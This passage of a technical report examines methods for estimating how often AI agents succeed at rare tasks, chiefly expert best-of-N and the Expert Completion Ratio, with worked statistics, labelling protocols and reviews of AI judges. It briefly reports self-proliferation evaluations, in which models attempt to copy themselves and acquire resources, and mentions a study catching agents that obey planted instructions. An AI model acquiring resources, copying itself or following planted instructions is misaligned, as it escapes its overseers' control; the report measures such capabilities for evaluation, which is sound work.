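| marathon_pace | 25% | 0.0% |
| fibonacci_square | 29% | 1.7% |
| debugging_program | 40% | 5.0% |
| secret_santa | 48% | 1.7% |
| collatz_sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| scavenger_hunt | 79% | 0.4% |
| freon_volume | 91% | 0.2% |
| food_sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| double_then_double | 96% | 0.4% |

All ten estimates are too low. They average 3%, compared with 58% for the full runs, and leaving out the failures can only have raised them. They also don't put the tasks in the right order. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.06, where 0 would mean no relationship. For example, the estimate for agent_script, which the agent almost always failed, is twice the estimate for double_then_double, which it almost always solved.

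The task double_then_double has eight easy steps. If the expert takes the top message every time, the estimate is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or 0.39%, which matches the 0.4% in the table. More runs would not have raised the estimate, because no eight-step run can score higher. At the high end, the 13.8% for collatz_sequence is above 1/8, so at least one of its runs must have taken no more than two steps. The estimates seem to depend heavily on how many messages the agent needed.

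The researchers report 10 samples per step in their forum post and 16 in their paper, but the ten estimates are the same in both. The discrepancy matters little here because it changes only the lowest possible factor, from 1/110 to 1/272, and not the upper limit of 1/2.

### What the method is useful for

Expert best-of-N does not require anyone to list the milestones in advance, so it suits tasks with many possible routes. It can also reveal behaviour that full runs would almost never show. Suppose a task has four steps and 5% of the agent's messages are useful at each. Unaided, the agent succeeds once in 160,000 attempts. With 16 samples at each step, the expert finds at least one useful message 56% of the time and gets through all four steps in about one run in ten. The evaluator can then read a complete solution made of the agent's own messages.

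Højmark and colleagues consider the method far less scalable than milestones because an expert has to review several messages at every step. The expert can stop reading at the first useful message, however, so in the four-step run above they read 7 messages out of as many as 64.

The bits also measure help on a continuous scale, so they can separate models that never succeed. In *Gemma 2*, Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested three Google models on ten tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. No model completed any task unaided. To solve all ten, Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed 13,026 bits of expert help, Gemma 2 27B needed 12,462 and Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046. The models passed 16, 22 and 25 of 45 milestones respectively, which ranks them in the same order.

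Much of a total this large may come from scoring text written by humans, where every unlikely token adds bits. Choosing among samples is probably not the main source, because at 8.1 bits for the last of 16 positions, it would take more than 1,600 steps to reach 13,026 bits. Even the lowest total would convert to a probability of completing all ten tasks with more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. The comparison between models is more informative, because all three faced the same tasks and a trivial step would have added about the same number of bits for each.

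## Counting the sampled messages that make progress

The Expert Completion Ratio uses the same N sampled messages as expert best-of-N, but the expert records how many of them are useful rather than the position of the first useful one. Dividing this count by N gives the step rate, a direct estimate of how often the agent would have made progress at that step on its own.

### The procedure

Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method as a hybrid of milestones and expert best-of-N, with each message treated as a small milestone of its own (fidgetsinner is a co-author's username). An evaluator carries it out like this:

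1. Each time the agent is due to write a message, sample N messages and keep any duplicates.
2. Have the expert decide which of them make progress, and divide their number by N.
3. Carry out the action in the best message and prompt the agent again.
4. When the agent solves the task, multiply the step rates. If the run doesn't get that far, its estimate is zero.
5. Repeat the whole run a few times and average the estimates, including the zeros.

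The researchers used 10 samples per step and three runs per task. They also sorted the messages by perplexity, a per-token measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. Sorting made grading easier but does not affect the count.

Suppose the expert in the four-step run from the previous section looks at 10 messages per step and finds 9, 3, 10 and 6 of them useful:

| Step | Position chosen | Factor in expert best-of-N | Useful messages | Step rate |
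|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Whole run | | 1/288 | | 0.162 |

The estimate is 16.2%, about 47 times the 0.35% from expert best-of-N. At step 3 every message makes progress, so the step no longer lowers the estimate. An evaluator could add any number of "hello world" steps to the end of this task without changing the result. Counting requires more reading, because the expert has to judge all 40 messages instead of stopping after 7.

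Each duplicate counts separately because the method measures how often the agent writes something useful. If seven of ten samples are the same correct command and the other three are different mistakes, the step rate is 70%, but removing duplicates would lower it to 25%. If the repeated command were a mistake and the other three messages were useful, removing duplicates would raise the rate from 30% to 75%.

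For the same reason, the evaluator has to sample with the settings the agent will use. Højmark and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely messages even more likely, so it could raise the rate at a step where the most likely message is right and lower it where that message is wrong.

### When the estimate is right on average

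Suppose each message at step k is useful with probability sₖ, independently of the others. The count cₖ then averages N × sₖ, and the step rate cₖ/N averages sₖ. Suppose also that all useful messages at a step are equally good, so that later rates stay the same whichever one the expert continues from. The counts at different steps are then independent, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Over K steps, the average of

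c₁/N × c₂/N × … × c_K/N

is therefore s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K, which is the probability that the unaided agent writes a useful message at every step. This is also the task success rate, provided that a message without progress always ruins the attempt. A later section examines this proviso and the assumption that useful messages are equally good.

The argument depends on including stalled runs as zeros, because leaving them out would raise the average. If no message is useful at some step, the product is zero whatever the later counts would have been, so recording zero gives the same result as finishing the calculation.

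Since the 1950s, physicists have used a similar calculation to study chain molecules, which they model as paths on a grid that never visit the same point twice. *From Rosenbluth Sampling to PERM* (2012) describes Rosenbluth sampling, in which a program builds such a path one point at a time. At each point, the program counts the free neighbouring points, multiplies a running weight by that count and moves to one of the free points at random. The average weight is the number of possible paths. On a square grid, the first three steps have 4, 3 and 3 free points, which gives 36 equally likely paths. Of these, 28 have 3 free points for the fourth step, and the 8 that form a U have only 2. The weights are therefore 108 for the 28 paths and 72 for the other 8. The average over all 36 is exactly 100, the number of four-step paths.

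A path can also reach a dead end with no free neighbours. *Polymer Simulations with a flat histogram stochastic growth algorithm* includes these trapped paths in the average with a weight of zero, as the Expert Completion Ratio does with stalled runs.

Rosenbluth sampling picks the next point at random, whereas the expert picks the best message. Random choice would make the Expert Completion Ratio unbiased even if some useful messages were better than others, because each sampled message would contribute, on average, 1/N times the success rate that follows from it, and these contributions would add up to the right total. An expert who can recognise the best message pushes the estimate up, because the later step rates then reflect a better route than the agent would usually take. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues face a related problem with their upper bounds for milestones, which hold only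 if each rate limits the agent's chances after every possible history, not just on average.

### Stalled runs

How often a run stalls depends on the useful share of messages and on N. The chance that none of N messages is useful is (1 − s)ᴺ:

| Useful share | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
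| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

When N is 10, a step with a useful share of 5% stalls 60% of runs. In the other 40%, the measured rate at that step averages 12.5%, because it can't be lower than 1 in 10. An evaluator who left out the stalled runs would overestimate the success rate by a factor of 2.5 with one such step and about 6 with two.

Keeping the zeros makes the average right, but any one set of runs may still be misleading. With three runs, as in the ten-task trial, the chance that all three stall at the 5% step and give an estimate of zero is 21%. Polymer researchers call the equivalent loss of long paths attrition, and it gets worse with length. In a task with 20 steps and a useful share of 20% at each, about 90% of runs stall before the end.

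Sampling again only when the first ten messages contain nothing useful raises the average estimate. At a step where 5% of messages make progress, the first ten all fail to make progress about 60% of the time. If the evaluator then draws one new batch of ten and uses its count, the average estimated rate becomes 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 8%. It is safer to find the hard steps in a trial run, set a larger N for them in advance, and leave the trial run out of the estimate.

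Taking more samples at the hard steps can save a lot of effort. Suppose a task has 19 steps where 90% of messages make progress and one where only 5% do, so the agent succeeds 0.68% of the time. With 10 samples at every step, or 200 messages in total, the estimate's standard deviation is 160% of the true success rate. With 80 samples at the hard step and 6 at each of the others, 194 messages reduce the standard deviation to 87%, and the hard step stalls fewer than 2% of runs.

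### What the expert's time buys

To compare the method with full runs, we can ask how many full runs would have the same variance. The exact variance formula for milestones also holds for steps under the assumptions above. For K steps that all have the rate s, it becomes

p² × [(1 + (1 − s)/(sN))ᴷ − 1],

where p = sᴷ is the true success rate. For 20 steps at a rate of 0.7 and N = 10, the bracket is (1 + 0.3/7)²⁰ − 1, or 1.31. The success rate is 0.7²⁰, about 1 in 1,250, and M full runs have a variance of p² × 1,252/M. The two are equal when M is about 950. An expert who judges 200 messages in one run therefore gets the precision of about 950 full runs.

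The estimate is still imprecise. Even 950 full runs would contain fewer than one success on average, and the estimate from one expert-guided run has a standard deviation of 115% of the true rate. Reducing that to 10% would take about 130 expert-guided runs and 26,000 judged messages.

At a step rate of 0.9, the same task succeeds 12% of the time and the 200 judgements are only as informative as about 29 full runs. Suppose that a full run costs $10, which AISI gives as the average for its cyber tasks, and that an expert charges $100 an hour and judges one message a minute. The judgements then cost about $330, and generating the 200 messages costs another $100, the same as ten 20-step runs. At a step rate of 0.7, this total of about $430 replaces full runs that would cost $9,500. At 0.9, it replaces full runs that would cost $290, so it would be cheaper to run the whole task 29 times and have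 a program check the answers.

The saving also depends on how the difficulty is spread across the steps. In the next table, the success rate stays at about 1 in 1,250 and the task always has 20 steps, but the difficulty is concentrated in fewer and fewer of them. The other steps always succeed, and the expert judges 200 messages in every run that finishes.

| Difficult steps | Rate at each | Runs that stall | Equivalent full runs |
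|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 0.01% | 950 |
| 10 | 49% | 1% | 740 |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 420 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 94% | 67 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 99% | 10 |

In the last row, the method has no advantage over running the task ten times, because the one step that matters is sampled ten times either way. So the method helps with tasks that are hard because they are long. It helps much less with a task that depends on one rare insight, unless the evaluator can identify the step that requires it and sample that step far more heavily.

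The evaluator can use extra judgements for more samples per step or for more runs. If all useful messages are equally good, more samples per step are slightly better. In the example with a rate of 0.7, the estimate from a single run with N = 30 has a standard deviation of 57% of the true rate, compared with 66% for the average of three runs with N = 10. However, separate runs can take different routes, and a large difference between their estimates would suggest that the choice among useful messages matters.

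Very long tasks require too many judgements for a human expert. The ten-task trial limited each run to 30 messages, so a run with N = 10 needs at most 300 judgements. An attempt with 500 steps would need 5,000 judgements, which would take about 83 hours at a minute each.

### The trial on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the ten tasks they had used for milestones and expert best-of-N. The table compares the method's estimates with results from the 100 full runs per task under both grading rules.

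| Task | Full runs, milestones enforced | Full runs, final answer only | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| marathon_pace | 20% | 25% | 8.2% |
| fibonacci_square | 27% | 29% | 36.6% |
| debugging_program | 30% | 40% | 29.8% |
| secret_santa | 38% | 48% | 36.4% |
| collatz_sequence | 72% | 76% | 64.8% |
| scavenger_hunt | 46% | 79% | 36.7% |
| freon_volume | 58% | 91% | 23.9% |
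| food_sales | 73% | 95% | 69.6% |
| double_then_double | 96% | 96% | 98.4% |

The estimates are far better than those of expert best-of-N but less accurate than those from milestones. The next table gives the mean absolute error (the average distance between an estimate and the full-run rate) and the rank correlation with the rates for the final answer only.

| Method | Error, milestones enforced | Error, final answer only | Rank correlation |
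|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Expert Completion Ratio | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Expert best-of-N | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Each milestone estimate uses 100 runs per milestone, while each Expert Completion Ratio uses only three guided runs, so some of the error is due to chance. For a four-step task with a success rate of 40%, the average of three runs with N = 10 has a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. The results of the full runs also vary by chance, so even a perfect estimate would have an average error of about 3 points. An error of 8 points against the runs with milestones enforced is therefore not much larger than expected from so little data.

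The error of 20 points against the final answer is probably not due to chance, because the method's estimates are too low on eight of the ten tasks, by up to 67 points. More than two-thirds of the total error comes from freon_volume, scavenger_hunt and food_sales, which are also the tasks where the milestone estimates were furthest below the final-answer results. The Expert Completion Ratio doesn't require fixed milestones, so in principle it should give credit for runs that skip an intermediate result. But the prompt asked for every result, so the expert may have marked messages that skipped one as useless. The agent may also have recovered from messages that looked like mistakes.

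On freon_volume the estimate is low even compared with the runs that had to pass every milestone. Stalled runs may be part of the reason. A stalled run counts as zero, so two finished runs at 36% and one stalled run would average 24%. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

The improvement over expert best-of-N is clearest on the easiest task, double_then_double, where the estimate rises from 0.4% to 98.4%. The method gives 98.4% if all ten messages are useful at each of the eight steps. The result is below 100% because Højmark's team used a prior, explained in a later section, that allows for a small chance of failure even after ten useful messages out of ten. The agent failed in 4% of the full runs. Three guided runs contain 240 judged messages, the same number as 30 complete attempts, and at that failure rate they would contain no mistakes about 29% of the time.

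The trial provides little evidence about how well the method estimates rare successes, which is its main purpose. Only agent_script has a success rate below 20%. Its estimate of 0.8% is close to the 1% measured with milestones enforced and about a quarter of the 3% measured by final answer, but both measured rates are very uncertain. The mean absolute error is barely affected by mistakes in such cases. An estimate of zero for agent_script would have been off by only 0.03, even though it would have wrongly implied that the agent could not do the task.

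Højmark's team says it chose easier tasks because compute was limited and low success rates take a lot of resources to measure. These 2024 agents made short attempts that bear little resemblance to what agents do in 2026. The researchers expected the method to be better calibrated than expert best-of-N and recommended it as an alternative, but they warned against using it, milestones or expert best-of-N for critical decisions. Only full runs seemed reliable enough to them on realistic tasks.

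### Multiplying rates on newer models

Nobody appears to have published another test of the Expert Completion Ratio since. The closest evidence is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which checked the multiplication itself on 19 recent models. Agents had to repair broken requests to web services and finish a job. Each subtask was set both on its own and in a chain of up to 20, so the researchers could compare the product of the separate pass rates with the pass rate for the chain.

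For chains of two subtasks, the product predicted a pass rate of 84.3%, and the agents passed 84.4%. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, and the agents passed 74.4%. The figures for chains of 20 exclude two groups of tasks with many chains that no model could pass.

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can pass a chain without completing every subtask. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Second, a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the rest, so its successes are correlated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such correlations limit how far the product of separately measured step rates can be from the whole run's success rate.

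Both problems should affect the Expert Completion Ratio less. It multiplies rates only for steps that the agent takes in the run, so a subtask that the agent can skip doesn't have to lower the estimate. It also measures each rate given the agent's own earlier messages. Take the earlier example of an agent that succeeds only when it starts with a workable plan, which happens 10% of the time. An expert who can tell the plans apart counts about 1 useful message in 10 at the first step and 10 in 10 at every later step. On average, the estimate is the correct 10%, rather than the 1% estimated from milestones.

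The failures in *APIFlow-Bench* are less encouraging for the method, because many of them come from a single step. In 169 of 219 failed runs on the same 20-subtask chains, the agent brought the web service into the correct final state but then submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all of these runs came from two chains, and on one of them only 4.2% of attempts passed. If an agent got its last message right that rarely, an evaluator who sampled the message ten times would find no correct version about 65% of the time and would get stuck, after the expert had already judged every earlier step.

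## Deciding whether an action makes progress

The Expert Completion Ratio depends on what the expert counts as progress. Højmark and colleagues left this to the expert's judgement and published no detailed rule. Two careful experts could therefore read the same ten messages and disagree, so that one might count three as progress and the other five. If they differed like this at each of ten steps, the first would estimate a success rate of about 1 in 169,000 and the second 1 in 1,024.

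An evaluator has to decide in advance what question the expert will answer, what the expert can see while answering it, and how to treat messages that neither help nor harm.

### What to ask the expert

When success is rare, asking the expert whether each message helped works better than asking whether the agent will now succeed, because the second question doesn't separate useful messages from useless ones. Suppose a task has ten steps, half of the agent's messages are useful at each step, and any useless message ruins the attempt. The agent succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. A useful first message raises its chance to 1 in 512, and a useless one lowers it to zero. An expert asked whether the task will now succeed should answer "no" in both cases, which gives an estimated step rate of zero even though half of the messages are useful.

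*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of AI judges for agents that operate a computer, defines a correct action as one that raises the probability of success, a redundant action as one that leaves it the same, and an incorrect action as one that lowers it. If the probability is the agent's own, this definition misclassifies easy steps. An agent that always gets a step right has the same chance of success before and after it, so a necessary action would count as redundant and the step rate would be zero instead of 100%. It is safer to say that a message makes progress if it correctly does something the task still needs, including finding out something the agent needs to know.

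Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, instead ask whether an action is a genuine attempt at the user's task, so inefficient, exploratory and even unsuccessful actions can pass. This test suits their aim of catching agents that obey planted instructions or cause damage, but an agent that tried to do the task with no idea how would get a step rate near 100%. Some training methods are much stricter and reward an action only if it matches a reference solution, which, as *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out, may penalise valid alternatives.

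Suppose a script crashes because it can't read dates in one format, and the reference solution corrects the line that reads them. The three definitions give very different rates for the same four messages:

| Message | Genuine attempt | Matches the reference | Does something still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the line that reads the dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a function that accepts both formats | Yes | No | Yes |
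| Lists the files in the folder again | Yes | No | No |
| Rewrites an unrelated function by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Step rate | 100% | 25% | 50% |

### Judging with and without the consequences

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI judges' assessments depend on the question asked and the context shown. The tests were mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent follows instructions such as putting a heated mug on a table. The main judge was JEV, a model that returns a choice or a score instead of text. It scored every action in 462 recorded runs, with the whole run visible.

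One question asked for the probability that the agent would complete the task after the action. The other was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" The researchers then compared the scores of milestone actions, which achieve a subgoal, with those of actions that changed nothing:

| Question | Milestone actions | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing | Gap within a run |
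|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Did the action help? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The success question separates actions poorly because a judge that can see the whole run can see its ending, which is the same for every action in the run. All six models that Liu's team tested had a larger gap with the question about helping than with the success question.

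Seeing what happened after an action also affected JEV's scores. In one run, the agent put an unheated mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. When JEV could see only the part of the run up to each action, it gave 0.79 to putting the unheated mug in the cabinet, but only 0.23 to going to the microwave and 0.20 to opening it. When it could see the whole run, it gave 0.60 to putting the unheated mug in the cabinet, 0.50 to going to the microwave and 0.76 to opening it. The premature placement still scored higher than going to the microwave, so seeing the whole run reduced the mistake but did not eliminate it.

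This is a problem for the Expert Completion Ratio because, if an expert judges ten sampled messages and the agent carries out one, the other nine have no consequences to inspect. Liu and colleagues conclude that models like JEV are best used after a run and are less suited to filtering actions during it. Like a filter, an expert counting useful messages has to judge them before seeing their consequences. Waiting to see what the chosen message leads to would not help, because the count would then mix one label made with hindsight and nine made without.

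The evaluator could instead run all ten actions in separate copies of the environment and show the expert the immediate results. In the ALFWorld study, showing JEV the immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in its ranking of a run's actions, compared with 3.30 places when it was shown the rest of the run. However, the immediate result can mislead. JEV's score for putting the cold mug in the cabinet rose to 0.90 when the result showed that the mug was there.

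Letting the agent continue from every sampled message would show what actually happens after each one, but a 20-step run with ten samples per step would need 200 continuations. If success is rare, nearly all of them would fail, including most that started from a useful message.

A human expert may need hindsight less than JEV does, because anyone who knows how to do the task knows that the mug has to go in the microwave first. This advantage disappears when the expert doesn't know a solution. On a network like Zero Energy, which had no planted way in, an expert would often have had to guess which of ten probes would make progress.

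### Exploratory and redundant messages

Many steps are neither useful nor harmful, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels these neutral. An effective step is correct and clearly advances the task, a harmful step is wrong or counterproductive, and a neutral step is reasonable but achieves little. Trying a valid web address that turns out to be down is neutral, and so is restating a plan. Repeating a failed action without any substantial change is harmful.

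Their dataset contains 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 runs, in which five models attempted 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks. The table shows how different treatments of neutral steps would change a step rate. The rates are this report's own calculation from the published shares of each label, weighted by the number of steps in successful and failed runs. The last column compares the most generous treatment with the strictest over ten steps.

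| Source of tasks | Neutral counts as failure | Neutral left out | Neutral counts as progress | Ratio over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 53% | 57% | 60% | 3.4 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 38% | 42% | 48% | 9.3 |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 77% | 80% | 81% | 1.7 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 66% | 69% | 70% | 1.7 |

These are shares of the steps in whole runs, not of messages sampled at one point, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. They also include inherited errors, because Fan and colleagues label every step that depends on an earlier mistake as harmful until the agent corrects that mistake. An expert-guided run should contain fewer such steps because it continues from the best message each time.

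Leaving neutral messages out of the calculation is usually the best choice. For example, 30% of the messages at a step might be effective, 20% neutral and 50% harmful. If a neutral message only uses up a turn, the agent faces the same choice again, so its chance of writing an effective message before a harmful one is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Counting neutral messages as failures gives 30%, as if a wasted turn ended the attempt, and counting them as progress gives 50%, as if it completed the step. The 37.5% figure assumes that the agent has enough turns left to waste some, which may not be true near the end of a 30-message limit.

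### How well experts agree

Raw agreement can look high because one label is common. If two experts each marked a random 95% of messages as useful, they would agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa (κ), which is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible: (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fan's two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps with a κ of 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%.

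Other studies have measured agreement on different labels. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) splits the judgement about each step into four parts: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces how errors begin and develop in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. *LocalLSTC* (2026) labels what went wrong in whole runs, and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) labels whether whole runs succeeded.

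| Study | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a step was effective, neutral or harmful | 89.1%, κ 0.77 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Subgoal targeted; feasibility; progress; completion | κ 0.99; 0.85; 0.87; 0.94 |
| Ning and colleagues | Whether an action served the user's task, and if not, how it went astray | κ 0.84 |
| *Failure as a Process* | Start, cause and development of errors | κ 0.78 to 0.94 |
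| *LocalLSTC* | Seven problems in whole runs | κ 0.47 ("other") to 0.79 (loops) |
| Lù and colleagues | Success of whole runs | 89.3% |

Only the first two rows are about progress, and several of the figures probably understate how hard this judgement would be for the Expert Completion Ratio. Ning's team removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area, before measuring agreement. *CUARewardBench* largely left out redundant actions because they were hard to identify reliably. Both annotators in *Failure as a Process* started from the same AI-written draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

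Fan's annotators could also consult official solutions and labels from three AI models. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing the AI labels, their labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI labels made the work easier without badly biasing it, though some copying would also produce a five-point drop.

None of the six studies had people compare several messages sampled at the same point. If two experts make independent mistakes equally often on a yes-or-no label, 89% agreement means that each is wrong about 6% of the time, and 84% agreement means about 9%. Experts may be wrong more often than this because they can share a misconception and agree on the wrong label.

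### How labelling errors compound

Even error rates this low can make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose an expert recognises 95% of useful messages and wrongly passes 10% of useless ones. At a step where 30% of messages are useful, the expert passes

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355

of them on average. The measured rate is 1.18 times the true rate, and over ten such steps the estimate is 1.18¹⁰, or about 5.4 times too high. The same expert's errors have different effects on other tasks (own calculation):

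| True rate at each step | Measured rate | Estimate over ten steps, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 0.67 times |
| 70% | 69.5% | 0.93 times |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 35.5% | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 18.5% | 470 times |

At low step rates, the expert sees many useless messages that could be passed by mistake and few useful ones that could be missed, so the errors raise the estimate. Above a step rate of two-thirds, they lower it. The expert would therefore overestimate the success rate of an agent that rarely succeeds and underestimate that of a reliable one.

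These factors assume that the expert always continues from a message that is actually useful. At the 30% step, about one in five of the messages the expert approves as useful is useless. If the expert picked from the approved messages at random, only 11% of runs would get through ten steps without a bad pick. If a bad pick also always ended the run with a score of zero, the average estimate would be 60% of the true rate. So the overestimate occurs when the expert is good at spotting the best message but too generous to the others.

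An evaluator who knew both error rates could correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-pass rate and dividing by the difference between the pass rates for useful and useless messages. Here that gives (0.355 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.3. But the false-pass rate has to be known precisely. An estimate from 40 useless messages would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A false-pass rate of 5% would give a measured rate of 32%, and one of 15% would give 39%. Compounded over ten steps, these measured rates differ by a factor of seven. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 900 messages known to be useless.

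This correction needs more than the expert's overall accuracy, because two experts with the same accuracy can bias the estimate differently. The expert above labels 91.5% of the messages at the 30% step correctly. An expert who never passes a useless message but misses 28% of the useful ones would be just as accurate, but their ten-step estimate would be 28 times too low. An evaluator therefore needs two separate rates. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports both in its tests of AI judges: recall, the share of good steps the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad steps it rejects.

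### Whether an AI model can replace the expert

AI judges are far cheaper than people. Liu's team paid about $30 for JEV to score every action in 19,200 training runs. The same money would buy 18 judgements from a human expert at the rate assumed earlier, $100 an hour and a minute per message.

Models are also less accurate. Fan and colleagues tested 20 of them on their labelled steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label 81.6% of the time but located the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The two models whose mistakes were analysed in detail erred towards the positive label, especially on neutral steps, which is the worse direction when step rates are low. Accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points on the longest quarter of runs. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would have to check this on labelled messages.

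Agreement between raters on easier material may not hold for real agent steps. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorted sentences describing agents into types of action such as planning or retrieval. Two people agreed with a κ of 0.87 on 20 new sentences, and an AI model agreed with one of them at 0.74. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared an open-weight model with a person on 56 real steps and found κ between 0.11 and 0.43 for four similar categories.

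The paper that proposed the Expert Completion Ratio raises a more basic objection. It advises against letting a language model grade tasks with low success rates, because the model would be grading solutions to problems it cannot reliably solve.

The ALFWorld study is partly a counterexample. JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, but a small model trained with its scores completed 82.9%. The same model trained only on whether runs succeeded completed 72.8%. Recognising a good action can therefore be easier than choosing one. However, JEV's scores worked best for training when it had seen the whole run. When it could see only the past, the trained model completed 78.3%, and in the mug example JEV preferred the same shortcut it often favoured when acting.

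Training also tolerates judging mistakes that the Expert Completion Ratio does not. *PRO-CUA* notes that training averages a judge's errors over many actions, but when a judge picks the action to carry out, a single wrong preference can decide what happens. The Expert Completion Ratio uses the judge to pick the action and also multiplies the judge's errors in its counts. The objection therefore still holds when the judge has no reference solution and would make the same mistakes as the agent. It is weaker when the judge is a different model with a solution to check against.

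The agent under test should not grade itself. An agent that mistakes a wrong command for a right one when acting will probably make the same mistake when judging. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents could report what stage they had reached in customer service tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they started making changes and after they finished, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra was always right in between, but only 48% of the time after it finished. Reporting a stage differs from judging a message, but both require knowing what remains to be done.

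An AI judge can still be a useful second opinion. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts and agreed poorly, with a κ of 0.40, but an AI judge agreed with their majority verdict at 0.71. The study attributes this to the majority vote, which evens out differences in the experts' strictness. Agreement between AI judges is less reassuring, because two models can easily miss the same errors. AI judges may also disagree with each other. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models labelling types of failure had κ values between 0.23 and 0.64, and human experts had to settle the conflicts.

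### A labelling protocol

An evaluator could put these findings into practice as follows:

1. Label whole messages, even those that contain several commands, because the message is what the agent samples. Different logging tools divide the same run differently, which is one reason Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, built software that makes the unit explicit.
2. Write down the question, for example "Does this message correctly do something the task still needs?", with examples of effective, neutral and harmful messages. Give the experts a reference solution if there is one, and tell them that other valid routes count.
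3. Have two experts practise on messages from the agent under test. The annotators in *SWE-chat* (2026) revised their instructions until they agreed on all the labels for ten items. *OSReward* (2026) recommends testing judges on the kind of runs they will actually face, because agents differ in how they write and how they fail.
4. Freeze the instructions and measure agreement on new messages. Report κ as well as raw agreement.
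5. At each step of the real run, shuffle the N messages and group identical ones so that they get the same label. Hide the model's name and any AI labels.
6. Have both experts label every message separately before the agent carries out any of them. If they may see immediate results, provide these for all N messages.
7. Let the experts discuss their disagreements and choose the message to continue from, but keep their original labels. If two experts cost too much, the second can label a random sample of the steps.
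8. Do not change a count later because the chosen message turned out badly. The experts can't make the same correction for the messages they rejected.
9. Calculate the estimate separately from each expert's labels, and with neutral messages left out, counted as failures and counted as progress. If the results differ by a factor of ten, sampling more messages will not make the estimate more reliable until the experts have a clearer definition of progress.

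## Turning step counts into a task estimate with a confidence bound

The four-step run in the earlier example had 9, 3, 10 and 6 useful messages out of ten, which gave an estimate of 16.2%. Rates estimated from only ten messages are very imprecise. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robots, lists the 95% confidence interval for each count out of ten. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%, and ten out of ten with any rate above 72%.

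Multiplying the lower ends of the four intervals gives 1.5%, and multiplying the upper ends gives 49%. This range is too wide, because all four counts are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction. To get a sensible upper limit, the evaluator has to describe the uncertainty at each step and then combine those uncertainties.

### From a count to a distribution

The usual approach is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, which here is a probability distribution over the possible values of a step rate s, and updates it with the count. The standard choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

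sᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹

for two positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b).

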